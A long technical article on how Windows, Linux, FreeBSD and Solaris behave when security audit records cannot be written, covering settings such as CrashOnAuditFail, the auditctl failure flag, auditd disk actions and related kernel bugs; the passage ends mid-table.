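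Solaris can be set to halt through a kernel panic, an emergency shutdown that leaves the kernel's normal work unfinished. Oracle says an administrator can recover the queued records by hand from a crash dump, a copy of memory saved as the machine stops. The event that caused the panic is not in the queue, so the administrator has to reconstruct it from traces elsewhere in the dump. If the machine fails to save a dump, both the queued records and those traces are lost.

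FreeBSD's fail-stop state is designed to halt the machine in a more orderly way. The kernel stops ordinary processes before they start another auditable system call, while a worker thread keeps writing queued records. Once the queue is empty, the thread forces the log file to disk and halts the machine.

The code appears to fall short of that aim. The worker moves waiting records from the shared queue to a private list before writing them, but does not check the private list when testing whether the queue is empty. It could therefore stop the machine after writing the first record of the final batch and lose the rest. FreeBSD also stops at once, losing the current record, if free space falls below a fixed minimum, for example because another program has filled the disk.

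A halt can also come too late to stop the action that triggered it. Linux writes the record of a system call as the call ends. If the kernel has no room for the record at that point and panics, a file that the clerk asked to delete may already be gone. If the clerk only asked to open a file, the panic still prevents them from reading it, because the kernel has not yet returned control to their program. But if the kernel queues the record and the audit daemon finds the disk full several seconds later, the clerk may already have read the whole file.

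The National Computer Security Center advised administrators to check that the audit settings chosen beforehand were still in force when a system restarted after a failure. It also recommended copying the trail to a removable medium from time to time to limit the loss of records.

### Why the recorder needs exemptions

The audit daemon makes a system call when it writes to its log. If an audit rule covers that call, the kernel creates a new record for each write, which the daemon must then write too. This is worse on a system that suspends processes when the queue is full, because the daemon goes to sleep waiting for space that only it can free, and every other suspended process waits with it.

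According to a comment in Faith's file, the kernel must never make the audit daemon wait, because the daemon has to empty the queue. The same applies to a process that holds the lock on the audit settings, since anyone else trying to change them would have to wait too. Exemptions are hard to get right, and in Linux they have caused a bug.

Other systems exempt more than the recorder. FreeBSD's fail-stop setting does not stop processes with a particular privilege. OpenVMS never suspends real-time processes or certain critical ones, and administrators can exempt others by process number. Each number stays exempt after its process ends until an administrator deletes it. If the system later gave the same number to a new process, that process might be exempt by accident.

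Processes exempt from suspension keep producing records, and nothing slows them down. On OpenVMS, they can fill the audit server's memory. The system must then crash, ignore new messages or discard old ones. A system that suspends most processes therefore needs a separate response for the ones it cannot suspend.

The person repairing the fault also needs access. HashiCorp's *Blocked audit devices* warns that when a full disk blocks Vault's log file, an operator cannot fix the problem by adding another audit device or moving the log. HashiCorp gives no reason, but Vault would probably have to log that change like any other request. The operator has to free disk space from outside Vault, using a login that does not depend on passwords stored in Vault.

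IRIX produced no audit records in single-user mode, so an administrator could archive and delete old logs without creating new ones. Nobody could later use the trail to check what that administrator had deleted.

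## Windows: shutting down when the security log cannot be written

The Windows shutdown setting that Microsoft ties to C2 and Common Criteria certification is a value called CrashOnAuditFail in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its configuration, under the key HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Control\Lsa. Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail* lists three possible numbers:

| Value | Meaning |
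|---|---|
| 0 (default) | The halt is off. Windows keeps running even when it cannot record events. |
| 1 | The halt is on. Windows stops when it cannot record an event in the security log. |
| 2 | Windows has stopped for this reason. Only members of the Administrators group can log on. |

Administrators set the value to 0 or 1, and Windows itself sets it to 2. Administrators can edit the registry directly or enable the policy "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits", which sets the value to 1. The policy is in the Security Options folder, under Local Policies in the security settings. Group Policy, the Windows system for managing many computers centrally, can apply it across an organization.

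The halt is also off if the entry is missing. Windows 2000 did not create the entry, and on Windows NT 4.0 administrators turned the halt off by deleting it.

Microsoft's registry reference says that a change to this setting requires a restart, but its policy page says that the change takes effect without one. The difference may depend on how the administrator makes the change. Anyone who has edited the registry by hand should restart the machine before relying on it to halt.

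### From a full log to a working server

Suppose the payroll server runs Windows with CrashOnAuditFail set to 1 and a security log that never overwrites old events. At 3:10 a.m. the log reaches its maximum size. The backup then opens another file, and Windows cannot write the record to the log.

Just before it crashes, Windows changes the value from 1 to 2, according to TechsHelps' *When the Security Log Is Full*, which reproduces Windows NT 4.0 documentation. The screen then shows stop error C0000244 with the message "An attempt to generate a security audit failed." Depending on its settings, the machine may restart by itself, according to an overview on TechNet, a Microsoft site for administrators. By 3:15 the server could be back on the network and answering simple monitoring checks while refusing connections from every payroll clerk.

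An administrator has to do the following:

1. Log on with an account in the Administrators group.
2. Save a copy of the security log, then clear it.
3. Set CrashOnAuditFail back to 1.
4. Restart the server.

The second step is urgent because the log is still full after the crash. Windows NT recorded no auditable actions between the restart and the moment somebody cleared the log. Only administrators could log on during that time, but they also have the most power to alter files or settings. The restriction therefore protects the payroll from ordinary clerks but not from an intruder who has an administrator's password.

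An administrator resetting the value may also have to correct the entry's data type. Microsoft's *Issues that occur when the crashonauditfail registry value is set to 1*, written for Windows 2000, warns that the type may have changed from REG_DWORD, an ordinary number, to REG_NONE, which has no defined type. This may be why some of Microsoft's other instructions involve deleting the entry and creating it again.

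Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail in effect* (2005) gives such a procedure for mail servers. The administrator deletes the CrashOnAuditFail entry, saves and clears the log, restarts, and checks that users can open their mailboxes. The administrator then creates the entry again with the value 1 and restarts a second time. The extra restart lets the administrator check the server before the halt is active again, but until then the server keeps running even if it cannot write to the security log.

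Setting the registry value to 0 turns the halt off only until Windows next applies Group Policy, which sets the value back to 1. An administrator who wants the halt off for longer has to change the policy too, or the server may halt again.

### Events that record a change or a recovery

Windows writes event 4906 to the security log whenever the value of CrashOnAuditFail changes. Microsoft's *4906(S): The CrashOnAuditFail value has changed* explains that this happens even if the administrator has turned off auditing of policy changes. Microsoft recommends an alert for every such event. The event records the new value but not who changed it.

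An unexpected change from 1 to 0 deserves particular attention because the server will then keep running when its log fills. Splunk's detection rule *Windows Audit Policy Auditing Option Modified* flags changes to this value as possible tampering with the audit settings. The rule monitors the registry, so it does not depend on event 4906 reaching the security log.

Windows logs event 4621 to report that an administrator has recovered the system and that other users can now log on. The message ends, "Some auditable activity might not have been recorded." The audit trail may therefore be incomplete even though the system failed closed. Microsoft's *4621(S): Administrator recovered system from CrashOnAuditFail* does not explain which activity may be missing. The most likely candidates are records that were still in memory when the machine stopped and anything an administrator did before clearing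 the log.

The event is also an unreliable sign that the server is working again. Microsoft's description says that Windows generates it after a restart while the value is 2. At that value only administrators can log on, which contradicts the event's message, so the administrator should test by logging on with an ordinary account.

### How the log's retention method changes the outcome

Whether a full log triggers the halt depends on what Windows does with old events. Microsoft's *Event ID 1104* describes three retention methods for the security log, and the policy documentation mentions a fourth, which overwrites events only after a set number of days.

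| Retention method | What happens when the log is full | Does the halt trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite events as needed | New events replace the oldest ones | No |
| Archive the log when full | Windows copies the log to a dated file and continues recording | Only if Windows cannot make the copy |
| Overwrite events older than a set number of days | New events replace only those that are old enough | Yes, if none is old enough |
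| Do not overwrite events | Windows cannot record anything until an administrator clears the log | Yes |

If an administrator turns on the halt but leaves overwriting on, a full log will never stop the server. The administrator may wrongly believe that the server will stop before it loses any records.

If the security log is set to "Do not overwrite" and the halt is off, Windows keeps the old records and loses new ones once the log is full. Windows NT administrators could end up with this combination by following Microsoft's C2 tool, which required "Do not overwrite" but marked the halt as not required, as Offenberg noted in *Using the NT Resource Kit C2 Configuration Manager*.

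Archiving avoids both losses for as long as the disk has room for the copies, because it gets around the maximum log size but not the size of the disk. On the payroll server, where the backup produces far more records than anyone expected, the archives would eventually fill the disk.

Microsoft has had to fix two faults in how Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 halt when the security log cannot be written. If the disk volume holding the log was full, these versions kept running even with the halt on, because Windows treated a full disk and a full log as different events. The files in Microsoft's fix date from January 2011. Servers set to archive their logs had the opposite fault: they halted when the log reached its maximum size, before Windows had tried to make the copy. The files in that fix date from July 2011. An administrator with either version should check that both fixes are present.

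Problems may also begin before the log reaches its maximum size. Microsoft warned that on Windows 2000 they could start when the log reached 200 to 300 megabytes, even if the administrator had allowed 4 gigabytes. An administrator who expected a 4-gigabyte log to last three weeks might have had less than two days.

Microsoft's *How to troubleshoot Active Directory replication error 5 in Windows Server* lists "Overwrite as needed" among the settings that make domain controllers prone to full logs. This is probably a mistake, perhaps through confusion with overwriting by days. According to the other documentation, overwriting lets the log recover by itself, and Microsoft recommends it elsewhere to prevent a lockout.

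Windows records event 1103 when the security log is approaching its maximum size and event 1104 when it is full. When the log is set to "Do not overwrite", Microsoft advises immediate action on event 1104, but if the halt is on, there may be no time to act. An alert on event 1103 is therefore more useful. A later event 1102 or 1105 indicates that the log is accepting events again.

### The other trigger: a full queue

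Windows queues audit records from its kernel before they reach the security log. According to Microsoft's *Bounds*, the reference for the registry value that sets the queue's size, the default upper limit is 12,288 records. When the queue exceeds this limit, Windows discards every new record until the queue shrinks to a lower limit, 8,192 by default.

Because of the gap between the limits, Windows loses more records in each overflow. It has to write about 4,096 queued records to the log before it accepts another. If it can write 1,000 a second, it discards every new record for about four seconds, even though the queue has space for most of that time. An administrator can raise the upper limit to as many as 655,360 records.

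If CrashOnAuditFail is 1, Windows halts when the in-memory queue of audit records is full. This can happen under any retention method, even when the disk is almost empty, because overwriting old events does not make Windows store new ones any faster. TechNet's overview is therefore wrong to say that the halt occurs only when overwriting is off. A halt caused by a full queue probably loses more records than one caused by a full log, because thousands of records are in memory when the machine stops.

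A burst of activity can fill the queue. Microsoft's *Event ID 1101* gives the example of a busy domain controller with full auditing, and recommends faster hardware or auditing fewer events. A broken connection to the event log service, the Windows equivalent of the audit daemon, can also fill the queue. If an intruder stops that service, a server set to halt should shut down once the queue is full, while one that isn't keeps running and loses the records.

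The *Bounds* reference warns that Windows gives no notice when the queue is nearly full or has overflowed. Later versions at least log an event, listed in Microsoft's Common Criteria appendix, when audit messages are lost. According to EventSentry's *Event ID: 4612*, this event includes the number of messages discarded.

Some halts had causes other than a shortage of space. On Windows Server 2003, an ordinary shutdown could trigger the stop error if something tried to write an audit event at the wrong moment, according to Microsoft's *You receive a "Stop error 0xC0000244 {Audit Failed}" error message*. Clients could not use the server after it restarted. Microsoft issued a fix.

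### Mail servers, web servers and domain controllers

Restricting logons to administrators affects more than people at a keyboard, because programs and network requests also log on, mostly with accounts that lack administrator rights.

When an anonymous visitor requested a page from Microsoft's web server, IIS, the request ran under one of two special accounts on the machine. Neither account had administrator rights, so once the value was 2, IIS refused even visitors who did not need a password. Microsoft's *Users cannot access Web sites when the security event log is full* lists the errors they saw, including HTTP 500 (an internal server error) and HTTP 401.1 (invalid credentials), neither of which suggests a full log.

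Users of Microsoft's mail server, Exchange 2000, could not open their mailboxes in a browser or in Outlook. The server's delivery service could also fail to log on to the message store. Administrators could still access their mail, so one who tested only their own mailbox would have found nothing wrong. On a database server running Microsoft SQL Server, non-administrators received a message that their login did not come from a trusted connection.

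A lockout on a domain controller can affect other machines. A domain controller stores an organization's user accounts, checks passwords and regularly copies changes from other domain controllers. If its CrashOnAuditFail value is 2, this copying fails with error 5, "Access is denied." The controller could then miss a new password or the removal of a dismissed employee's account. Microsoft also reported slow logons and trouble with DNS, the service that translates computer names into network addresses.

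Domain controllers are also among the machines most likely to halt, because they record so many logons. If an organization applies the policy to all of them with the same log size, a busy morning could halt several in quick succession. The remaining controllers would then handle more logons, and their logs would fill faster.

The cause can take a long time to find. Microsoft's guide to error 5 lists thirteen possible causes, only one of which is CrashOnAuditFail. According to the guide, some Microsoft support engineers have fixed the error even when the value was 0 or 1, by clearing the log again, deleting the value and restarting. The registry value may therefore not always match the machine's behaviour. When several unrelated services start refusing ordinary users at the same time, a sensible first step is to check for event 4621 and a recent stop error.

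### Microsoft's warning

Microsoft describes the setting as turning a repudiation threat into a denial-of-service threat. Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something because there is no record of it. Microsoft's example is a backup operator who denies having copied or restored data. With the halt on, the operator cannot copy or restore data unrecorded, but anyone who can generate enough events, such as repeated failed logons, may be able to shut the server down.

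The halt can also damage data, and that loss may be worse than a few hours of missing records. Windows stops before programs can finish their work. NTFS, the Windows file system, protects its own structure during a sudden shutdown, but Microsoft warns that some applications' files may no longer be usable. On the payroll server, the directory of files should survive, but a payroll database that was halfway through an update might need to be repaired or restored from a backup.

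Microsoft still presents shutting down as the countermeasure for lost security events, but warns of a significant administrative burden, especially when the log is set to "Do not overwrite". The trade-off is less even than Microsoft's description implies, because a shutdown always denies service but only partly protects against repudiation. Records in memory may still be lost, and administrators can act before the log is cleared.

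Web server operators can avoid the lockout by overwriting old events, auditing fewer events or turning the halt off. Microsoft objects that all of these defeat the halt's purpose, but auditing fewer events need not. If the administrator of a payroll server removed the rule that records every file the backup reads, the log would take weeks to fill, and the server would still halt rather than let a clerk open the payroll unrecorded.

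### Current Windows versions and baselines

The setting appears to work the same way in current versions. Microsoft's server documentation lists no differences in the policy since Windows Server 2008, although it covers only versions up to 2012 R2. The page for Windows 10 and 11 gives the same default and warning.

Microsoft also publishes security baselines, sets of recommended settings for each release. *Windows Server 2025, security baseline* (Munck, 2025) announced changes in areas such as account lockout, the Kerberos login system and printing. The audit halt is not among the highlighted changes in that baseline or its February 2026 revision, version 2602 (Redmondmag, 2026).

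That does not settle what the baseline recommends, because a baseline can carry over an older value without comment. Turbot's *Windows machines should meet requirements for 'Security Options - Audit'* describes a compliance check for machines in Microsoft Azure that includes the halt. Other hardening guides differ. STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2012 / 2012 R2 Member Server Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2015) specifies the value 1 unless availability is an overriding concern, while a rule published by Tenable specifies that the policy be disabled. An administrator should look up the value in the baseline files, which Microsoft distributes in its Security Compliance Toolkit, and compare it with the registry on each server.

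## Linux: the kernel's failure flag and the audit daemon's disk settings

A Linux server fails closed only if an administrator has set two controls, whereas a single registry value determines whether a Windows machine stops when it cannot record an event. The kernel's failure flag covers records lost before they reach the audit daemon, and the daemon's settings in /etc/audit/auditd.conf cover a disk that is low on space, full or faulty.

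### The failure flag

Administrators set the flag with auditctl, the command that configures the kernel's side of auditing. Its manual page, *auditctl(8)*, gives three values for the option `-f`:

| Value | Name | What the kernel does when it loses a record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | silent | Carries on |
| 1 (default) | printk | Writes the reason to its general message log and carries on |
| 2 | panic | Stops the machine |

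The page's examples of failures are an error in sending records to the daemon, a full queue, a shortage of kernel memory and too many records per second. The page suggests that secure environments will probably want the value 2.

In the kernel source file by Faith, the kernel counts each record loss it notices and usually prints the running total to its message log, whatever the failure flag's value, including 0. Setting the flag to 1 adds a line giving the reason for the loss.

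An early manual page for programmers, Grubb's *audit_set_failure* (2006), swapped the first two values, listing 0 as the logging option and 1 as the silent one. Anyone who relied on it and passed 0 to get messages about lost records would have turned some of them off. The page listed value 2 correctly. A later version, *audit_set_failure(3)*, dated June 2015, has the right order, but an undated copy of the old page is still on the web. The corrected page also describes value 1 as logging the audit record itself. In Faith's file, however, the flag only controls the line with the reason. If the queue is full, the kernel has not yet created a record to print.

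At value 2, the kernel can panic even when the queue is not full. It panics if it cannot determine the security label of the process it is recording, or cannot set up an audit connection for a new network namespace. Containers use network namespaces to get a separate view of the network, so a memory shortage while starting a container could bring down the whole host.

An administrator can lock the audit settings by putting `-e 2` at the end of the rules file. The kernel then refuses and records any attempt to change the flag until the machine restarts. This stops an intruder with administrator rights from turning off the panic setting, but it also stops an operator who needs to do so to keep the server running. The lock does not prevent anyone from stopping the audit daemon.

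### What the kernel does when it creates a record

Suppose a clerk opens a payroll file on a server with a queue limit of 8,192 records and the default waiting time of 60 seconds. In Faith's file, the kernel goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the process is exempt from the queue limit. The audit daemon is exempt, and so is a process whose command or message the audit system is handling at that moment. The clerk's program is not.
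2. It compares the length of the queue with the limit. If the queue is within the limit, it goes straight to step 4.
3. If the queue is over the limit, it wakes kauditd, the thread that empties the queue, and puts the clerk's program to sleep. If there is room within 60 seconds, it goes on to step 4. If the time runs out, or if the process cannot safely sleep, it raises the loss counter and acts on the flag. At 0 or 1, the clerk's program continues without a record.
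4. It sets aside memory for the record. If there is none, it raises the loss counter and acts on the flag.
5. It fills in the record, checks any limit on records per second, and adds the record to the queue. If the rate is too high, it discards the record, raises the counter and acts on the flag.

When the queue is full, a Linux server with the failure flag at 2 first suspends the processes that can wait, and panics if one of them waits too long. If a process cannot wait, the server panics at once.

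Nobody can kill a process while it waits in step 3, because the kernel puts it into a sleep in which it ignores signals. Administrators can set the wait to at most ten minutes, so Linux has no equivalent of the indefinite suspension described earlier.

The `--backlog_wait_time` option sets the waiting time in kernel ticks, not seconds, and the number of ticks per second depends on how the distribution built its kernel. The default of 60 seconds is 60,000 ticks on a machine with 1,000 ticks per second and 15,000 on one with 250. An administrator who types 60 and expects a minute gets less than a quarter of a second on either machine.

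The wait also affects servers that fail open. Each process gets its own 60 seconds, so if nothing is emptying the queue, a server with the flag at 1 can delay every auditable action by a minute before dropping the record. For users, this delay is as bad as a halt. An administrator who puts availability first should set the wait to zero, or to about a second, which is enough for a short burst to pass.

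Two other limits can cause problems when the failure flag is 2, the panic setting. A queue limit of 0 means no limit, so a stalled queue grows until the machine runs out of memory. The first record over the limit on records per second causes a panic, so a site that wants to halt on lost records should leave that limit off, which is the default.

The kernel writes some events in several pieces that share a timestamp and a serial number, and each piece goes through the steps above. An event can therefore reach the trail with parts missing, for example with the system call but without the file name.

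When an administrator resets the loss counter with auditctl, the kernel writes a record containing the old total. Scheduled resets would put the number of lost records into the trail, near the other records from the period when the losses occurred.

### The main, retry and hold queues

The kernel queue consists of three queues. New records join the main queue, and the thread kauditd tries once to send each one to the audit daemon. If the attempt fails while a daemon is connected, the record moves to the retry queue, which is for brief problems. If no daemon is connected, the record can move to the hold queue, which keeps records for the next daemon that starts. Moore, who maintains the kernel's audit code, described the hold queue as a place for the events that led up to the daemon going offline. An investigator would most want to see those records after an attack.

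When a daemon connects, kauditd sends the held records first, then the retry queue and then the main queue. Each queue can hold records up to the backlog limit, so a limit of 8,192 allows about 24,600 waiting records. They are all in memory, so a panic or a power cut would destroy them.

The backlog figure in `auditctl -s` counts only the main queue, so it can be zero while thousands of records wait in the other two queues. A monitoring program should also check the number of lost records and the daemon's process ID, which is 0 when no daemon is running.

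The hold queue works only if the administrator has enabled auditing at startup by adding `audit=1` to the kernel's boot options. Without that option, the kernel tries to copy the record to its message log and then discards it without counting the loss.

### Failures that the flag does not cover

The most important gap in the failure flag's coverage is a dead audit daemon. In 2015 a user complained that on some servers the kernel's message log filled with audit records when the daemon failed, even with the flag at 0. Grubb (2015), in *Failure flag "0" doesn't work*, replied that this was expected because the flag does not cover that failure.

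The gap matters more to someone who has set the flag to 2. If the daemon crashes on a payroll server that started without `audit=1`, the machine does not panic. Clerks keep opening files, and their activity is recorded only in the kernel's message log. The kernel limits how many lines it writes there, so on a busy server most of the records are lost.

With `audit=1`, the same server keeps the records in the hold queue and panics when that queue overflows. The failure flag then does take effect after the daemon dies, but only once 8,192 records have accumulated. A quiet server might run for hours before that, and an administrator can restart the daemon in that time without losing any records.

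A daemon that freezes without exiting has much the same effect. Kauditd's attempts to send records time out, and the records move to the retry queue. After five failed attempts in a row, the code in Faith's file handles those records almost as if the daemon had exited. Without `audit=1`, the kernel prints what it can and discards the records without counting them. The option is worth setting on every audited server, including one that fails open, because it lets an investigator see that records are missing.

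Losing records early in startup also never halts the machine. The kernel starts with the flag at 1 and has no startup option to change it, so lost records can cause a panic only after auditctl has loaded the rules file.

Neither control covers a record that a program fails to submit. Grubb (2026) announced a new version of the audit package on July 23 and, in a follow-up, reported a fault in it. The kernel limits command names to 15 characters, but part of the startup system was sending names of 19, and the new version rejected the whole message instead of shortening the name. The kernel never received those messages, so it did not count them as lost. Grubb wrote a correction and planned a second release for the following week.

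### The audit daemon's disk settings

Debian's *auditd.conf*, the manual page for the daemon's settings file, lists 29 keywords. Four of them decide what happens when the disk is in trouble:

- `space_left_action` applies when free space falls below a first threshold.
- `admin_space_left_action` applies at a second, lower threshold.
- `disk_full_action` applies when the disk is full.
- `disk_error_action` applies when the daemon cannot write for another reason, such as a hardware fault.

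Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* and two rules in its *CIS Red Hat EL8 Server v3.0.0 L2.audit* explain the main values, though not every keyword accepts every value.

| Value | What the daemon does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | Nothing | Fails open |
| syslog | Writes a warning to the system log | Fails open |
| email | Writes the warning and emails a chosen account | Fails open |
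| exec | Runs a script | Depends on the script |
| suspend | Stops writing records to the disk | Fails open |
| single | Switches to single-user mode | Fails closed |
| halt | Shuts the system down | Fails closed |

The disk setting "suspend" stops the daemon from writing records, while the processes that need a record keep running. The daemon also keeps running and presumably still takes records from the kernel. If so, the kernel's queues stay short, and the kernel never panics even with its failure flag at 2. A server with the flag at 2 and the disk settings at "suspend" looks strict in a quick review, but when the disk fills it keeps running without writing audit records.

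With "exec", a script can free space by moving old logs to another machine. The daemon passes the script no parameters, and the script has to tell the daemon to resume logging when it finishes, which it can do with auditctl's "resume" signal. A script that crashes halfway could leave the server running without records, so the script needs its own alarm.

With the "syslog" setting, the audit daemon writes no more than five warnings in a row about a disk error, according to Tenable. If the disk fails on a Friday evening, the warnings may stop within seconds and could be far back in the log by Monday morning.

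The log size settings can make the disk settings irrelevant. If `max_log_file_action` is "rotate", the daemon starts a new file when the current one reaches its maximum size, and deletes the oldest once it reaches the file limit. The logs then normally never fill the disk, so the daemon never halts the machine, but audit records from three weeks ago may be gone. The value "keep_logs" keeps every file.

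Recent versions of the audit package have changed how the daemon deals with low disk space. The notes for audit 4.0.4 beta, from 2025, list a warning that the daemon broadcasts at startup if its settings could halt the system. This helps an administrator who has inherited a server and does not know about the setting. Grubb's *audit-4.1.4 released*, from early 2026, lists a change that keeps the daemon from blocking while it handles a disk space alert. Before that, a slow alert could presumably stop the daemon from reading records and cause the queue to overflow.

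### Sample settings for failing closed and failing open

The table shows one possible set of choices for each approach. The first four rows are kernel settings, and the rest belong in auditd.conf.

| Setting | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel startup options | `audit=1 audit_backlog_limit=8192` | `audit=1 audit_backlog_limit=8192` |
| Queue limit | `-b 8192` | `-b 8192` |
| Wait, at 1,000 ticks per second | `--backlog_wait_time 60000` | `--backlog_wait_time 1000` |
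| Failure flag and lock | `-f 2`, with `-e 2` as the last line | `-f 1` |
| `space_left_action` | email | email |
| `admin_space_left_action` | single | syslog |
| `disk_full_action` | single | suspend |
| `disk_error_action` | single | syslog |
| `max_log_file_action` | keep_logs | rotate |

Tenable's rule allows either "single" or "halt" at the second threshold. "Single" is often the better choice for a machine with a console, because an administrator can free space before letting users back in. A halted machine may shut down again while starting, as in the Red Hat case described earlier. On a remote server without a console, single-user mode may be as hard to recover from as a halt.

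The second threshold should leave enough free space for the records still in memory. On the payroll server, the daemon would then act before 3:10 a.m., while it could still record what the clerks had been doing.

The fail-open column keeps the email warning, because someone needs to find out when a server continues without records. With "rotate", the server loses old records every day in normal operation, not only when something goes wrong.

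### 2013: a wait that never ended

Waiting for the audit daemon to empty the queue can hang the machine if the daemon has stopped. Capitulino (2013), in *avoid soft lockup in audit_log_start()*, reported a test machine that hung during its first restart after installation. The audit daemon had already stopped, but the program shutting down the others was still making system calls that needed audit records. The queue was over its limit, and nothing was emptying it.

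The kernel was supposed to wait for 60 seconds and then run the failure code, which would count the loss and act on the failure flag. An earlier change had broken this. When the time ran out, the remaining time became negative, and the code jumped back to the start of the loop. The queue was still full and there was no time left to sleep, so the code kept looping until the kernel's watchdog, which detects a stuck processor, intervened. The kernel never reached the code that reads the flag, so a machine would have hung whether it was set to panic or to carry on.

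Konstantin Khlebnikov had seen the same fault with another program, readahead-collector, which sometimes froze. It used the audit system to learn which files a machine reads at startup. Richard Guy Briggs of Red Hat showed how to reproduce the fault by starting the collector, pausing it and then running any ordinary command.

The main fix changed a few lines so that the loop ends when the time runs out. Briggs included it in a series of eight patches that also dealt with related problems:

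- After the first timeout, the kernel had been setting its waiting time to zero and never restoring it. A server that had once overflowed would from then on drop records immediately. The patch restored the waiting time after recovery.
- Startup could produce more than twice as many records as the default queue of 64 could hold before the daemon was running. A new startup option let administrators raise the limit.
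- The waiting time became adjustable.

Capitulino did not accept as normal behaviour that the fix still left a machine unusable for a minute. Khlebnikov answered that the developers had designed the code for auditing, so "it shouldn't loose messages too easily", and that the program misusing it should set a shorter wait. They disagreed about whether the kernel should fail open or closed by default. Because the wait is adjustable, administrators can decide this themselves, and the default is 60 seconds.

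Capitulino had also proposed that kauditd never block while sending a record to the daemon. The audit developers seemed to disagree, and Capitulino did not press the idea.

### 2021: a queue without a limit

Eight years later, Moore (2021), in *improve robustness of the audit queue handling*, described a similar problem on the other side of the queue. If somebody paused the audit daemon without killing it, the connection stayed open, so kauditd tried to send the next record and waited for the daemon to make room. With no time limit, it could wait for ever, and the main queue stopped moving.

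Ordinary processes would then wait 60 seconds and lose their records, which kept their contribution to the queue within the limit. Exempt processes kept adding records. In Faith's file, these include any program that is sending a message to the audit system, such as a login program reporting a login. The kernel makes such a program wait only after the program no longer holds the lock on the audit settings, and by then its record is already in the queue. With nothing removing records, the queue could grow until the machine ran out of memory.

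The kernel needed the exemptions described earlier, because applying the limit to every process could deadlock the machine. But the exemptions also meant that the limit could be exceeded.

Moore solved the problem by changing kauditd instead. It now gives up on a send after a tenth of a second, moves the record to another queue and continues with the next one. Moore chose the figure mainly by experiment and "gut feeling". The queue can still exceed its limit for a while under heavy load. In Moore's test, with the daemon paused and the kernel recording every system call, the machine shut down slowly but without a panic or a deadlock.

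The first patch left the retry queue without a limit on machines booted with `audit=1`, where the kernel does more to preserve records. The developers had expected records to stay in that queue only briefly. Moore's follow-up patch applied the backlog limit to it and stopped kauditd from looping endlessly over the same queue. A server with the flag at 2 can now panic because its retry queue is full, even if its main queue is nearly empty.

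NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, added the fault in June 2024 as CVE-2021-47603. It lists kernels from version 4.10.7 onwards as affected, with fixes in 4.14.259, 4.19.222, 5.4.168, 5.10.88 and 5.15.11. The fault is of little use to an attacker, because pausing the daemon takes administrator rights, and someone with those rights can do worse. It matters more when triggered by accident, for example if an administrator pauses the daemon while debugging and forgets to resume it.

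### 2026: a daemon that falls behind

The 2021 time limit had a side effect that developers traced in May 2026. The kernel sends records to the daemon over netlink, a general channel for messages between the kernel and programs. If the daemon is slow, for instance because of its disk, kauditd's tenth of a second runs out. Robaina (2026) explained in *prevent false ENOBUFS on timeout expiry* that the netlink code then wrongly treats the expired time as a request not to wait at all. It marks the connection as congested and reports the error "No buffer space available" to the daemon. Users of go-audit also see this error.

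Robaina wrote that the kernel drops the record without using the retry queue, while Grubb wrote that the record moves to the retry queue and is not lost. Faith's file supports Grubb, because kauditd keeps a record until the send succeeds and puts it on the retry queue if the send fails. The congestion is still harmful, because records back up in the kernel's own queues while the daemon catches up, and they can be lost there. Jakub Kicinski, who reviewed the patch for the networking side, understood the code to clear the congestion mark only after the daemon has read everything waiting for it. Grubb pointed out that a single thread in the daemon may be reading records from 32 processor cores.

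Robaina proposed changing the netlink code. Kicinski refused and asked for a fix in the audit system, since other programs manage with netlink as it is. Moore replied that auditing probably should never have used netlink, but that it was too late to change. In June Grubb (2026) settled for changing the daemon, which now sets an existing netlink option that turns off the congestion error. Grubb called it "not the solution I hoped for", because anyone writing another program that reads audit records will have to discover the same option.

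The July release of the audit package includes the change, and Grubb urged distributions to add it to their older versions. AlmaLinux's package repository shows that a Red Hat developer added it to version 3.1.5 on August 4, 2026. Updating the kernel alone does not provide it. An administrator can check for the fix by searching the audit package's changelog for "prevent netlink congestion". Sites that use a different daemon have to ask its developers.

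### Two cases from Red Hat's support pages

Red Hat's *VMcore analysis on "Kernel panic"* reproduces the last messages of a server that panicked because its audit queue exceeded the limit of 8,192 records. The queue held 8,193 records, and the loss counter was at 1.

The flag had worked as designed, since the machine stopped at the first lost record. But more than 8,000 other records were waiting in memory, and the panic, meant to prevent further losses, put them all at risk. Red Hat had a copy of the server's memory from the crash, so an expert might have recovered them. Without such a copy, the panic would probably have destroyed them.

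Telegraf, a program that collects performance figures, triggered the panic, but it did not necessarily cause the overload. It was only the process whose record did not fit in the queue. If an administrator had removed it, the next panic might have been blamed on a different program. The other records in the memory copy would help to show what filled the queue. Disk space may have had nothing to do with the crash, in which case the settings in auditd.conf could not have prevented it.

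Red Hat's *Audit daemon does not halt the system* describes a server running Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 whose audit disk filled up. The daemon logged that it was low on space and was halting the system, but the system kept running.

Red Hat's public summary does not give the cause, but it mentions that SELinux was on. SELinux is a part of the kernel that restricts what each program may do, and it may have stopped the daemon from starting the shutdown. The daemon depends on the rest of the system to carry out its halt, whereas a kernel panic needs no other program.

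The log message makes the second case worse, because an investigator would reasonably conclude from it that nobody could have used the server after that time, and might stop looking for later activity. To find out whether the machine really stopped, they need to check for a later startup message or activity in other logs.

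## Stopping only what cannot be recorded: Solaris, databases and servers

When the Linux audit queue is full, a process waits for at most ten minutes, and then the kernel drops its record or panics. Solaris can keep the process waiting until the fault ends. Some databases and servers can refuse a single request and continue answering others. On the payroll server, either method would keep clerks out of the payroll files after 3:10 a.m. while work that did not require auditing continued.

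### Solaris: the cnt and ahlt policies

Two policy settings determine what Solaris does when its kernel queue is full. The `cnt` policy applies to synchronous events, which belong to a process that can wait. If `cnt` is on, Solaris drops the record, counts the loss and lets the process continue. If it is off, Solaris puts the thread to sleep until there is room. The `ahlt` policy applies to asynchronous events, which have no process to suspend. If `ahlt` is on, the machine panics. If it is off, Solaris counts the loss and keeps running.

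An administrator turns a policy on with a plus sign and off with a minus sign, as in `auditconfig -setpolicy +cnt`. The command `auditconfig -getpolicy` shows the current settings. Oracle's *Audit Policy* (2020) describes all four combinations:

| Policies | Event with a process to suspend | Event without one | Where sites use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-ahlt +cnt` (default) | Drop the record and count it | Drop the record and count it | Where work must continue |
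| `-ahlt -cnt` | Suspend the thread until there is room | Drop the record and count it | Where synchronous records matter most and some asynchronous loss is acceptable |
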